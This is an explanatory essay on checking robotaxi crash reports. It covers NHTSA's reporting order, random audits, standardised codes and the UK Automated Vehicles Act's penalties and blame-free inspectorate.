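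Waiting for an auditor would delay reports, which is a good reason to let companies file first, but the reports can still be checked afterwards. NHTSA's other sources are much better for serious crashes than for minor ones, which rarely make the news or lead to a police report. The agency had the full video of the Cruise crash, but for most minor crashes it has only the company's form.

A random audit would get round most of these objections. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems. It could pick 2% of them after filing, or 109, and ask for the video and logs. If 5% of all narratives left out something important, the chance that at least one of those would be in the sample is

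1 − 0.95¹⁰⁹ ≈ 99.6%

If only 1% did, the chance would still be about 67%. If each audit took a company 20 hours, the total would be 2,180 hours a year, about 11% of the 19,208 hours that NHTSA already expects companies to spend on the order. The agency would need staff to review the material, and the sample would be too small to judge a company that files only a few reports. But no company would know in advance which of its narratives auditors would compare with the video.

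### Making the reports easier to check

As cheaper improvements, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS want NHTSA to publish one record for each crash, or at least to mark which of several records is the most complete. They also want a single identifier for each crash, because the current identifier is tied to the reporting company's vehicle. On two occasions in 2023, two Cruise cars sideswiped each other, and each car's part appears in the data as a separate incident.

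The proposal would replace some of the prose in crash reports with standard codes. NHTSA's databases of police-reported crashes already have codes for crash types and a common scale for injuries, and the order could adopt both. For damage, companies would choose from entries such as a scratched bumper, broken glass or a damaged sensor, where they now write vague phrases like "sustained minor damage". They could still redact parts of a narrative but not all of it.

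The researchers also want every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. NHTSA had already rejected collecting mileage through the order. It described the order as an early-warning system that was not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage when it investigates.

That fairly describes the order's purpose, but whether a problem is a defect also depends partly on how often it happens. Without mileage figures, outsiders couldn't assess Zoox's argument that its unnecessary braking was too rare to be a defect.

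Codes would make gaps in a developer's account easier to see, because an empty field is more obvious than a sentence missing from a narrative. They wouldn't make the developer honest. The proposals also still lack a field for why the car slowed or stopped, which is the most important one when a cautious car gets hit.

### What independent checking costs

Teoh and colleagues called coding narratives by hand unsustainable, and it is also slow. Their study appeared in July 2026 and covered crashes up to December 2024, so its newest crash was about 18 months old. Waymo had made its cars more assertive in the meantime. An independent study can be right about who was at fault in past crashes but describe software that is no longer in use.

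Official investigations also face a tradeoff between speed and depth. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation within weeks of the first known incident, but a year later it was still asking why the cars passed buses. The NTSB published a useful account of the January incident within two months by labelling it preliminary and leaving the cause open.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, since camera footage and logs can reveal how their software works. But an investigator can often publish the facts that matter for fault without revealing the design. A competitor would learn very little about the software from the car's speed, the gap behind it and what it braked for. A competitor would learn even less from a count of school-bus incidents, though the count could embarrass the company.

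If people can use a report to blame its author, the author will write less, and this loss of candour is the hardest harm to measure. Engineers who fear prosecution may also avoid recording doubts that would help others prevent the next crash. The usual answer is to protect truthful statements and punish false ones, and Britain has put a version of this into law.

### Britain's penalties for hiding the truth

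Under the Automated Vehicles Act, each self-driving vehicle that the government authorises must have a company responsible for it. The government can require that company to provide information and send staff for interview, and officials with a warrant can search its premises and computers. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

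That definition would easily cover Cruise's reports, since a car that drives off with a person underneath it is less safe than one that only fails to avoid hitting her. It might also cover Waymo's US 101 narrative, which left out the routing error, because a reasonable observer would probably think less of a system that can send a car onto a freeway it isn't qualified to use. The company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions.

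The maximum prison sentence is five years. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The longer sentence therefore applies to failing to disclose a known danger before the next crash, and wouldn't normally apply to a false account of a crash that has already happened.

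Companies can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. A senior manager who consents to the offence commits it too. The rules may require a company to name a person responsible for its information, and that person is also guilty unless they prove they took proper care. In the Cruise case, the penalties described earlier fell on the company.

The Act also generally bars prosecutors from using a statement that someone made in response to one of these official demands as evidence against them, unless the charge is that they gave false information. This protection covers only criminal cases, so a company might still worry about lawsuits.

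Almost none of this applies yet. The information powers and offences had not come into force by 12 June 2026, and Parliament's text marks the provisions on inspectors as not yet in force. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. A wider vehicle-tampering offence, which now covers self-driving software, took effect in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed in May, and Digital Policy Alert notes that these include rules on collecting and sharing information. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets a target of the second half of 2027 for the remaining regulations.

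### Inquiry without blame

Britain also plans a separate body of inspectors to investigate incidents. Under the Act, establishing blame or liability is "no part" of their purpose. According to the UK government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they could examine sensor logs and camera footage, interview witnesses and compel a company to hand over evidence if it refused to cooperate. They would publish reports and make non-binding recommendations.

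Their remit is much wider than NHTSA's reporting order. An incident counts if an authorised self-driving vehicle was on the road and the incident caused harm or could have done, even if there was no collision and nobody suspects the self-driving vehicle was at fault. The inspectors could look into a car that stopped in a live lane, a near miss behind a robotaxi that braked for no reason, or a Waymo that passed a school bus.

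A different regulator will decide on fines and suspensions. It won't be able to obtain the inspectors' evidence, so both may have to collect some of the same material. The government accepts this duplication so that people will talk to the inspectors more freely, although it hopes the inspectors can reuse data the regulator already holds.

The model comes from aviation, where Annex 13, the international standard for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation and keeps it separate from any proceedings about blame. Britain's existing investigators of air, sea and rail accidents follow similar principles. An airline can still be liable after a crash, but the investigators don't decide that.

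Separating investigation from blame helps with crashes between humans and robotaxis because investigators can report both that a driver followed too closely and that the car braked for no reason, without deciding which mattered more. Having to make that choice causes much of the trouble with a "primary contributor" figure.

Aviation has advantages that roads lack, though. Air accident investigators read the flight recorders themselves, while a robotaxi's recording normally goes straight to the developer. Airliners also crash so rarely that investigators can examine nearly every serious accident. Robotaxi companies file thousands of reports a year, mostly about minor damage, and no inspectorate will examine each one. The British inspectors may look for patterns across incidents, which could reveal a braking problem, but they would need reliable data on small crashes.

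Such an inquiry might also help an injured driver less than they hope. The inspectors could establish that the car braked for a plastic bag, which is what the driver needs to prove, but the government hasn't yet settled when courts may use the evidence inspectors collect. If it protects that evidence too strictly, the public will learn why the car stopped, but the driver may still have to sue the developer to prove it.
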